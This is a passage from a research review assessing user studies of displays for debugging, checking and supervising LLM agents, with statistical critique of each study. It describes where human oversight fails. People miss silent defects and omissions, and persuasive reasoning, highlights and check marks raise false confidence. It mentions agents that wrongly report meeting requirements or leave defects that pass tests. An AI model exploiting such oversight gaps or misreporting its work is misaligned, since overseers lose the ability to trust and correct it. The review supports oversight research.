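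Hutter and Pradel report statistically significant differences on both bug tasks, but the groups were too small for much certainty. On each task, three of five AgentStepper users succeeded, compared with one of six log readers. If the tool made no difference, an advantage at least that large would still occur about 20% of the time on a given task, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples. Combining the tasks lowers this to about 5%, but that calculation treats each person's two attempts as if they came from different people.

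Participants reported less frustration with AgentStepper (an average of 2.4 out of 7) than with the logs (5.4). On the comprehension task, AgentStepper users felt significantly more successful than log readers, although their median score was only three percentage points higher. With only six people in each group, this is weak evidence that a better display can improve people's opinion of their work more than it improves the work.

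### AGDebugger: testing a diagnosis

AGDebugger, a tool by Epperson and colleagues, lets developers edit an earlier message and see what the agents do differently. The tool returns the agents to roughly their state at that point and reruns them. Its overview shows each message as a small rectangle in a vertical column, coloured by type, sender or recipient. The new run appears as a second column beside the first, with a mark where the two diverge.

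This lets developers test whether the mistake they suspect was decisive. A developer who blames the orchestrator's vague instruction in the baseball run can tell the web surfer to sort the table first, then see whether the answer changes.

In the first part of the study, six people diagnosed one failed run with AGDebugger and another with a version that had no overview and could not reset the agents. They described the errors equally well with both. Five of the six still preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages. The comparison is fairer than most because both versions showed the same messages. However, six people are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

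In the second part, eight people had a list of known errors and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. They made 24 edits, of which fourteen made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Only two people succeeded, both by editing an early message. On average, participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 and the overview 4.1. They may have valued resetting because it helped them understand the agents, in which case its high rating would be a poor measure of how often it fixes a run.

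Agents may also behave differently each time they run, so participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference. The two successes may also have been due to chance, because no comparison group retried without editing. If an unedited retry worked one time in 20, then 24 retries would produce about one success on average. The real rate was probably lower, since the agents had consistently failed these tasks. Running each version several times, with and without the edit, would show whether the edits helped. *InconLens* (2026) presents a display for comparing repeated runs, which would suit this better than a single pair of columns.

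### What ratings can show

The evidence for two other tools is mostly ratings. XAgen, by Wang and colleagues, draws a workflow as a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools that light up as the run proceeds. A language model scores each task's output, and a ring around the task's node shows its average past score.

Eight people from the company where XAgen was developed used it to improve two deliberately poor workflows, one for designing a web page and one for academic writing. XAgen was compared with raw logs combined with AgentOps, a commercial monitoring dashboard, which is a tougher baseline than logs alone. Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction.

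The flowchart was the most popular feature, though several participants pointed out that the agents' outputs were still dense text. Some participants copied the judge's reasons into their new prompts. This saves time if the judge is right but puts its mistakes into the prompts if it is wrong, and the study didn't measure which happened more often. Wang and colleagues plan to measure how quickly people identify errors and how accurately they correct them.

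*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph display for research agents. The agent reports each finished subtask to a second model, which adds a node to the graph and links it to the steps that the subtask depended on. Five experts used the display in seven cases where agents reproduced research from the experts' own fields. On average, they rated the graph's usability 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.51 for reading dialogues, logs and code. This comparison needs caution because one of the scores behind the 2.51 is 0.8, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

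The experts also checked the graphs and found 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 links correct. I find these counts more useful than the ratings because they measure how accurate the graphs were. An accurate graph can still be hard to use. The largest one had 23 nodes, and 30 of its 32 links were correct, but the expert who checked it gave it only 2 out of 5 for both interpretability and usability.

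Some of the wrong links could seriously mislead a reader. When an agent started a new line of work late in a long run, the second model sometimes linked it to the end of the previous one, which made two independent experiments look like a sequence.

Ratings can show whether people would use a tool and what annoys them about it. For example, the people who tried TraceView told Sajadi and colleagues that they wanted short summaries on the nodes instead of labels such as "T0", which would be an easy change. But ratings can't establish that people diagnose failures correctly, since most participants in the first part of the AGDebugger study preferred the full version even though it didn't improve their diagnoses.

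The main results of the six studies are:

| Tool | People | Comparison | Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLLS | 12 | Log in time order | Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| | | | Confidence (out of 5) | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| VibeTrace | 20 | Terminal output | Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| | | | Time per question | 99.7 s | 44.0 s |
| AgentStepper | 12 | Log files in a code editor | Median comprehension score | 64% | 67% |
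| | 11 | Log files in a code editor | Bugs found | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| AGDebugger, part 1 | 6 | Same tool without reset or overview | Quality of error descriptions | Equally good | Equally good |
| AGDebugger, part 2 | 8 | None | People who reached the right answer | – | 2 of 8 |
| XAgen | 8 | Logs and a commercial dashboard | Ratings | Lower | Higher |
| Graph of Trace | 5 | Dialogues, logs and code | Usability rating (out of 5) | 2.51 | 4.29 |

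### Limits the studies share

None of these studies measured a false-alarm rate for whole runs. In the DiLLS and AGDebugger studies and in AgentStepper's bug tasks, every run had failed and the participants knew it, so someone who called every run faulty would have had a perfect detection score. AgentStepper's comprehension task came closest to testing detection. Participants had to say whether the agent had completed its work, but Hutter and Pradel report only the total score for all 14 questions.

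Most of the comparisons were with text. Many developers already have a trace waterfall, so they need to know whether a new display is better than that. None of the six studies compared its tool with a waterfall alone.

The samples were also small, with a total of 71 participants and 28 runs or workflows across the six studies. The number of runs matters as much as the number of participants. AGDebugger's study used only two runs, and if a display happens to suit the faults in those two, adding participants will make the result look more certain without showing that it holds for other runs.

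Every team tested its own tool, and all but the Graph of Trace team also chose the tasks. In the Graph of Trace study, the experts picked the papers to reproduce. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may have favoured Graphectory Viewer. Participants could often have guessed which tool the researchers had built, and may have rated it more generously as a result.

### Several changes at once

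Even when a tool clearly helped, it is hard to tell which feature was responsible, because each tool combined several. DiLLS arranged the log into layers, added generated summaries, marked failures and let people filter the steps. AgentStepper changed the layout, added summaries and provided a record of the files. XAgen combined a flowchart with an automated judge.

Adding one-sentence summaries to an existing log viewer is much less work than building a new display. But a summary can describe something that never happened, a risk that rearranging the original messages avoids.

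The summaries may account for much of the benefit. Hutter and Pradel credit them with helping people grasp each event quickly, and people who used DiLLS also praised them. AGDebugger's full version added an overview and a reset feature but no summaries, and people's error descriptions didn't improve. This evidence is indirect and comes from different tasks, but it is a good reason to test summaries separately before crediting the layout.

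Wang and colleagues plan to compare XAgen with versions that each lack one feature. This comparison would show what each feature adds when the others are present, but not what it would add to an ordinary log.

### An experiment that would separate them

A better design would combine two layouts with two kinds of text, making four displays. All four would use the same traces and give access to the same full messages, search function and file changes, so that nobody has evidence that others lack. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

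| Faulty runs caught | Log in time order | Layered display |
|---|---|---|
| Full messages only | 50% | 53% |
| With one-sentence summaries | 65% | 68% |

The full table shows that the complete new tool improved on the plain log by 18 percentage points, of which 15 came from the summaries and 3 from the layered display. A study that compared only the plain log with the complete tool might credit the layered display for the improvement.

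About half the runs should contain no mistakes, and participants should be told only that some runs may contain them. For each run, participants would say whether anything went wrong, name the step where it did, and rate their confidence. People outside the team that built the display should prepare the answer key beforehand, and graders shouldn't know which display each participant used. The experiment would measure how often participants catch failures, how often they raise false alarms, whether they identify the right step, how long they take, and how confident they are when wrong.

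The experiment should include crashes and loops as well as plausible steps with the wrong content, and report results separately for each type of fault. Some summaries should also be misleading, because otherwise the experiment would measure the benefits of summaries but not their risks. In the payroll run, for example, "Found the tax thresholds" would hide the mistake, while "Found the 2025 tax thresholds" would reveal it.

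Such an experiment is feasible, though it would be larger than any of the six. Suppose each person reads eight runs, one faulty and one sound with each display. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 65%, researchers would need about 167 readings of faulty runs per layout. Each person provides two per layout, so the experiment would need about 84 people, if the readings are treated as independent. At ten minutes per run, each person would read for 80 minutes. Adding a trace waterfall as a third layout would require about half as many people again, but would be worthwhile because many developers already use one.

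The reset feature needs a separate test, because it produces new runs as well as changing what people see. After everyone has recorded a diagnosis, half the participants could edit a message and rerun the agents, while the others could only rerun them unchanged. Both groups could then revise their diagnoses. Comparing the groups would show whether testing an idea improves diagnoses, and the unchanged reruns would show how often the agents succeed on a second attempt without any edit.

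## Experiments with people checking an agent's answer

Most of the developers in the debugging experiments knew that the run they were examining had failed. But someone who asks an agent to compare ticket prices has to decide whether to use the answer without knowing if it is right. Experiments on this decision include both right and wrong answers, so researchers can count missed errors and false alarms. These experiments are closer to oversight than the debugging experiments are, although participants still know that their job is to check.

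### Missed errors with the standard trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent system that operates a web browser. Its standard trace lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was the pizza order with the misleading log. Another was to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve people who completed the aquarium task ended up with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated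 it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of the three worked out the right answer.

Ten out of twelve is therefore the failure rate of the person and the agent together. It overstates how often people missed the error, since at least three of them had seen that a price was a guess. Participants also didn't always act on problems they noticed. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

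Some of the disagreements had no right answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation (the average, the highest price or the weekend price). In another task, one person accepted a list of five tuna recipes as good enough, despite knowing that a sixth belonged on it. The two later studies used questions with definite answers, which are easier to score but less like everyday requests.

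### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

In the second study, people checked finished answers with the help of three kinds of summary, which the researchers had made by hand:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions as boxes, joined by arrows in the order they happened.
- **Citations:** a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that linked to the evidence.
- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements that a right answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

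Clicking on an item in any of the summaries opened screenshots with the relevant parts marked. The full trace was always available too. The results were:

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

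This ranking is weak evidence, mainly because each design was tested with its own three questions, and the flowchart's questions may have been harder. People with the flowchart had to judge a list of family hikes in Yellowstone, while people with the specification had to judge a list of gyms near a museum in West Virginia. The scoring also differed, because the answer "insufficient information" counted as correct for both wrong answers in the citation set but for only one in each of the other sets.

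The numbers are also small. If the flowchart and the specification were equally good and all the judgements were independent, a gap at least as large as 9 against 15 would still occur about 14% of the time.

The specification may still have a real advantage, because a list of requirements gives overseers something to check even when they don't suspect an error. For example, a person who reads that every gym must be within five miles of the museum can check the distances. But people spent over two minutes longer per answer with the specification than with either alternative, and they went back to the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). Some of the improvement could have come from the extra time or the full trace.

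On average, participants liked the specification best and the standard trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the standard trace came first and the flowchart last. The researchers didn't test the standard trace alone, so the study can't show whether those eight were right about the trace.

### The same number of errors caught

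For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and compared it with the standard trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the matching step and screenshot, with the relevant text highlighted.

The researchers again wrote the requirements and placed the marks by hand, following the agent's trace. If the agent wrongly stated in the trace that it had met a requirement, the interface still showed a green check mark. This was sensible, because an automated version would often make the same mistake.

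Twelve new participants each judged four answers, two right and two wrong, with each display. They could search the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface (77.08%) and 35 of 48 with the standard trace (72.92%).

The published averages for time and confidence show where the two extra correct judgements came from, because only one breakdown of the 48 judgements fits them. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7:

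| Judgement | Number: standard | Number: new | Confidence: standard | Confidence: new | Time: standard | Time: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 13 | 3.54 | 4.23 | 271 s | 230 s |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 11 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 252 s | 234 s |
| Accepted a right answer | 22 | 24 | 5.05 | 4.71 | 208 s | 211 s |
| Rejected a right answer | 2 | 0 | 1.50 | – | 151 s | – |

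The new interface brought no measured improvement in the number of errors caught, since people caught 13 of 24 with either display. Accuracy differed only because people using the standard trace rejected two correct answers, which they did quickly and with very little confidence.

The new interface made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. On average, they were between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident with the standard trace and close to "quite confident" with the new interface.

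The change also made people's confidence less useful as a warning of errors. With the standard trace, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so rechecking the accepted answers they felt least sure about would probably have caught some errors. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in the right and wrong answers they accepted.

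### How certain these effects are

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the changes as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = (average with new display − average with standard trace) ÷ pooled standard deviation × correction for small samples

For confidence in wrong answers that people accepted, *g* is (4.82 − 3.64) ÷ 1.34 × 0.96, or 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For the time people took to find an error, *g* is −0.65, a medium effect in favour of the new interface. For accuracy, *g* is 0.18.

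Each estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data:

| Measure | *g* | 95% interval | Roughly what the interval means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 | Between no change and 2.5 points more |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 | Between 95 seconds faster and 7 seconds slower |
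| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 | Between a medium loss and a large gain |

The intervals are wide because the first row compares two sets of only 11 ratings, and the second compares two sets of only 13 durations. Of the three effects, only the increase in false confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The claim that people found errors faster is tentative because the interval for speed includes zero.

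Participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each display, but this doesn't prove that the displays are equally good at catching them. If the judgements are treated as independent, the data are compatible with the new interface raising or lowering the share of errors caught by as much as 28 percentage points.

The confidence result is also hard to interpret because, although each person used both displays, the 11 errors missed with one display didn't necessarily involve the same people or questions as the 11 missed with the other. If the new interface helped hesitant people catch errors but led some confident people to miss them, average confidence among those who missed errors would rise even if nobody became more confident. The result justifies measuring false confidence in larger studies, but it is too uncertain to be used to estimate its size.

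Free access to the web may have hidden a benefit of the display. Many participants did the task themselves, which would make the results similar for any two displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

### Why a wrong answer looks convincing

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that people take a reasonable-looking process as proof of a right answer. In the second study, six of the 12 participants gave this kind of reason for accepting a wrong answer. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical". Four people cited supporting evidence, which was real but didn't settle the question.

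A reasonable process is a fair sign that the answer is right, since people also cited it when they accepted right answers. It is misleading when the plan is sound but the agent carries out one step badly. Participants in the third study tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

Two of the four wrong answers in that study left something out. In one, the agent reported that no film met the user's criteria when one did, and in the other it named only one of three Apple directors who fitted a description. Everything in such a trace can be accurate, and highlights can mark only what the trace contains, so the reader has to notice what is missing.

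The explanation fits the second study better than the third. People in the third study cited a reasonable process less often when they accepted wrong answers, yet their confidence rose with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may also have contributed. One participant said the check marks made the system seem completely certain. Nobody has tested the interface with and without them, so this remains a conjecture. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does cite earlier research in which visual cues increased people's trust in explanations.

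The new interface also added highlights. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting directly. Language models marked the facts in their answers that came from the question, and 63 students saw either the answers with coloured highlights or the same answers without them. Half the answers were wrong, and students had up to two minutes for each.

With highlights, students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They accepted 84% of the right answers, up from 79%, but caught 55% of the wrong ones, down from 72%. This is better evidence than the check-mark conjecture because only the highlights changed. However, the students were checking short answers to arithmetic and reading questions, not an agent's run.

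Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy because most answers from language models are right. Their figures support this whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But overall accuracy is a poor guide when missed errors are much worse than false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, highlights would prevent about 51 false alarms and cause about 17 more missed errors. They would then do more harm than good if a missed error were more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

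### Explanations that persuade

Highlights and check marks are small additions to text that can be persuasive by itself. One early experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), had people check factual claims using ChatGPT's explanations. When the explanation was right, 87% of people's judgements were correct, compared with 61% when they had no evidence. When the explanation was wrong, only 35% were correct, compared with 49% with no evidence. The model is long obsolete, but a newer one that makes fewer mistakes could be just as persuasive when it is wrong.

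The content of an explanation may matter less than its presence. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people made decisions with advice from an AI that they knew lacked one important piece of information. They followed the advice 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. If people had been weighing the arguments, the extensive version should have made more difference. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an earlier study that similarly concluded that people treat explanations as a general sign of competence and don't judge each one by its content.

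In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who mostly couldn't check a language model's answers themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each person saw one of five versions: the answer alone, the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

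According to the abstract, reasoning traces increased acceptance of answers whether or not they were right. In the detailed results, however, the raw reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% but left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58%, while the arguments for and against lowered it to 47%. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of four or seven percentage points could easily be chance.

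Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped. When people found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only about half were right. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged more accurately. People may have called the reasoning helpful because it had already convinced them, so the rating doesn't explain their decision.

The results of these experiments look different when right and wrong answers are separated:

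| Source | What people saw in addition | Correct judgements when the AI was right | Correct judgements when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Requirements, highlights and links | 92% → 100% | 54% → 54% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Coloured highlights | 79% → 84% | 72% → 55% |
| Palod and colleagues | Raw reasoning | 60% → 75% | 46% → 46% |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 60% → 74% | 46% → 42% |
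| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 60% → 68% | 46% → 53% |
| *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* | ChatGPT's explanation | 61% → 87% | 49% → 35% |

In every row, people became better at recognizing right answers. They became better at catching wrong ones only when they also saw the case against the answer, and that improvement was small. An agent viewer could likewise list what might be wrong with a result beside the evidence for it. This would be easy to try, but none of these experiments tested it on agents' runs.

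### A graph that helped

One larger experiment had a more encouraging result, and its best display was a graph. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked university students to check four- to seven-step solutions to school arithmetic problems. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the faulty step.

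There were four formats, and each student used one of them. The first was plain text. The second was interactive text, which appeared one step at a time. The third presented the solution as lines of simplified program code. The fourth was a graph in which each node was a quantity from the problem or a calculated value, and the links showed the operations that connected them. The results for the 125 students in the analysis were:

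| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90% on the verdicts, better than the average in any group. The figures still show that the graph helped people catch errors. Students with the graph averaged 85.6%, so they must have rejected at least 84% of the wrong solutions, even if they accepted every right one. Students with plain text can't have rejected more than 82% of the wrong ones, even if they also rejected every right one.

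Each student saw only one right solution, so the verdicts can't show whether students with the graph also raised more false alarms. The ability to name the faulty step is more convincing evidence, because someone who merely becomes more suspicious will reject more solutions but won't get better at finding the mistake. A random guess at the step would be right only 14% to 25% of the time.

It is less clear that the graph itself made the difference. All three interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, summarized the key quantities and gave each variable its own colour. The graph beat plain text by 19 percentage points at identifying the faulty step, but interactive text also beat plain text, by 13 points. All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. The differences in time between pairs of formats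 weren't significant either. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, almost certainly by mistake, so the comparisons between pairs of formats are safer to rely on.

Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, give another reason not to assume that graphs in general help. They tried a node-link diagram of a language model's reasoning with four experts and dropped it because links crossed in long traces and readers had to hunt for the next step. Their main study compared raw text with a timeline and with nested blocks. The 18 participants understood the reasoning better with either display than with raw text, but they judged its correctness about equally well with all three formats (89% to 94%). Scores that high leave little room for improvement, so the study is weak evidence about harder cases.

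### Why the flowchart did badly and the graph did well

People caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart and at least 84% with the graph, although both draw steps as nodes joined by links. The results conflict less than they seem to because Zhou and colleagues compared their graph with plain text, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the flowchart with two other summaries. Nobody compared the flowchart with the standard trace on the same questions, so it may have been better or worse than no summary.

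The experiments also differed in several other ways:

| | Flowchart | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| What people checked | A browser agent's answer | A solution to an arithmetic problem |
| What the nodes showed | Selected actions | Quantities and calculated values |
| Where the evidence was | In screenshots, the full trace or elsewhere on the web | On the screen |
| Share of wrong items | Two of three | Nine of ten |
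| What people had to do | Judge the answer and explain why | Judge the solution and name the faulty step |

**Complete or summarized steps.** The arithmetic graph contained everything a student needed to spot a mistake, such as a node showing 12 × 5 = 50. A flowchart node might read "Check reviews", which doesn't show whether the agent read them correctly. In Munzner's nested model, the two diagrams use a similar encoding but a different data abstraction. This difference seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap, but it is a conjecture, because neither team varied only the amount of detail in the nodes.

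**Errors inside a step or missing from the record**

A flowchart can expose a missing step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the flowchart had no step checking whether a reviewer had children, which the question required. Another said the flowchart was of little use unless a whole step rested on a wrong assumption. This supports the explanation, but the evidence is only individual comments.

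Zhou and colleagues planted nine kinds of error, including missing steps and wrong calculations, and found no significant difference between the formats for any single kind. With about 31 students per format and one example of each kind per student, the experiment was too small to show which errors a graph reveals best.

People adjust their judgments to how often they expect a fault, and experiments on other tasks have tested this well. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood and knew how common they were. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them. When 90% were cancerous, they missed far fewer but wrongly flagged more than half of the healthy cells. Taking a majority vote among seven people made both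 problems worse, because everyone was biased in the same direction.

The arithmetic experiment had the same share of targets, with 90% of its solutions wrong. As far as the procedure shows, students weren't told this share, but after finding several errors in a row they may well have expected more. That expectation could have raised detection in all four groups. It can't explain why students did better with the graph than with plain text, because every group saw the same share of wrong solutions. Whether it explains any of the gap between the two experiments is untested.

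The effect matters more for agents that are usually right. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that even trained radiologists and airport security staff are more likely to miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target. Someone checking a reliable agent's work is also looking for something rare, so experiments in which at least half the answers are wrong probably overestimate the share of errors that person would catch.

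A third possible explanation is that the tasks differed in how easily people could check the answer themselves. University students can redo school arithmetic in their heads, but to check a list of hikes, someone has to find the right pages and read the reviews. Palod and colleagues offer some evidence that the ability to check matters. When people saw only the answer, they judged 80% of cases correctly if they had said they knew how to solve the problem and 47% if they had said they didn't. Seeing the raw reasoning raised the second figure to 59%. People rated their own knowledge, and the researchers couldn't assign it at random, so other differences between the problems may have contributed. This explanation has more support than the first two, though again from a different task.

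The students had to name the faulty step, which may have made them read each step instead of forming a general impression. Like the share of faulty items, this requirement applied to all four formats, so it could explain high scores overall but not the graph's advantage. Nobody has tested its effect here.

The explanations lead to different predictions for the payroll run, in which the agent used the 2025 tax thresholds for 2026. A flowchart of its actions would read "Find thresholds, update program, run tests", which is a reasonable process. A specification might show a green check mark beside "Uses the 2026 thresholds", because the agent had treated its figures as the 2026 ones. A graph modelled on the arithmetic one would have a node with the threshold figures and the title of their source table, which includes the year 2025. If complete nodes helped the students, this graph should help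 people catch the mistake. If the students did well mainly because they could do the sums themselves and expected errors, people could still miss the year.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by drawing each run as two graphs with the same layout, one showing only action names and the other also showing each step's inputs and results. Most of the runs should be sound, and some participants should know the subject well enough to check the answers unaided.

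## Supervising agents as they work, and supervising many at once

Someone checking a finished answer can take their time, but even then the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested didn't make people meaningfully more accurate. Someone supervising an agent as it works also has to decide when to look closely. A supervisor of several agents has to choose which one to look at, and with thousands of agents almost all of the record goes unread.

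### What makes people look closer

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two, it left a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, the defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained why. The study shows which cues make people suspicious, though it tested no new display.

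Participants readily found faults that came with a failed check, which they could hardly ignore because they weren't allowed to hand in a task until the checks passed. They did much worse on silent defects, which no check flagged, fixing only 28 of 71 (39%). Their confidence barely depended on whether they had succeeded. In the first round of three tasks, they rated it at 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 faulty programs they handed in.

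Few participants had simply waved the code through. Most did some checking of their own, but it often fell short:

| What participants did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect as a result | 26 |

(They fixed two more defects in other ways.) In one task, the agent added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the instructions wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time. Only 8% fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, yet average confidence on that task was still 4.08.

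In about half the tasks, then, people never had the decisive evidence. A display could supply some of it by listing the requirements that no test has covered. A general warning probably isn't enough, because the instructions had already warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

People may also become more careful for a short time after a failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from six people, and the paper's overall totals imply 2 of 11 instead, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern holds, people supervising a reliable agent will see few failures that prompt them to check closely, and the added care after each one will fade quickly.

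Feedback is more promising. After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had really done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks in the second round were better targeted, though no more frequent. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain.

The researchers also recorded gaze, pulse and typing. Gaze and pulse didn't reliably distinguish people who fixed a defect from people who missed it. Time on the task did, at 10.8 minutes for those who fixed it and 5.8 for those who missed it, although some of that time went into making the fix. Those who fixed it spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for the others. An employer who measured oversight by keystrokes could easily mistake careful reading for idleness.

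### Watching one agent

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave 22 people tasks on 16 deceptive web pages, such as one with a consent box already ticked. Each person did half of the tasks alone. For the other half, they watched a recording of Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, on a screen split between the agent's written plan and its browser. They could pause or abandon the recording but not redirect the agent.

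People watching the agent avoided the deception more often on ten of the pages, equally often on four and less often on two. (The paper's text gives 14 improvements, but its table shows ten.) This doesn't establish that watching made people vigilant. When Operator worked alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 deceptions and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five were the pages on which its supervisors did worst:

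| Deception | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

Each percentage is rough because it comes from only about 11 people. Still, a person may decide badly even when an agent asks for approval at the right moment.

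People who used the split screen said it was part of the trouble. Eight described switching between the panels and often missing actions while doing so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked and never noticed the manipulation around the others. Tang and colleagues had no single-panel version for comparison, so they can't say how much the layout was to blame. The explanation is plausible, though, because Cockburn and colleagues review an experiment in which drivers also did worse when they had to switch between views. Tang and colleagues suggest placing the agent's reasons on the web page, beside whatever it is acting on.

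In a larger experiment, reported in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how much the person delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did not help people as much in correcting such actions once they were visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that a risky moment needed their judgement.

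This result is somewhat discouraging for live timelines, which can help only after the agent has started to act. It favours the preparation that the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues already did. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later tool call. The payroll agent is an example, since its plan to find the 2026 thresholds was sound.

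AgentGUI, by Zhao and colleagues, lets users both monitor and steer agents. It draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Users can open a desk to see the agent's actions, files and commands, along with a timeline of how it spent its time. They can also interrupt the agent with a message, rewrite its task or hand the work to a different model.

Eight people answered questions about one finished run in AgentGUI and another in Hermes Dashboard, which is the ordinary viewer for the same agents and a tougher comparison than a raw log. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and got 93% right instead of 80%, though one score of 50% with the dashboard widened the accuracy gap. The questions were about specific facts, such as how long a stage took, and came with guidance on where to look. The experiment therefore supports using AgentGUI to look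 things up. It didn't test steering a live agent or monitoring several desks, which are the main reasons for having an office with many desks.

### Ten thousand logs

The longer of the two failed Magentic-One logs is 7,230 words, which takes about 30 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading 10,000 logs of that length would take about 5,000 hours. To finish in 88 hours, 57 people would have to read without pause.

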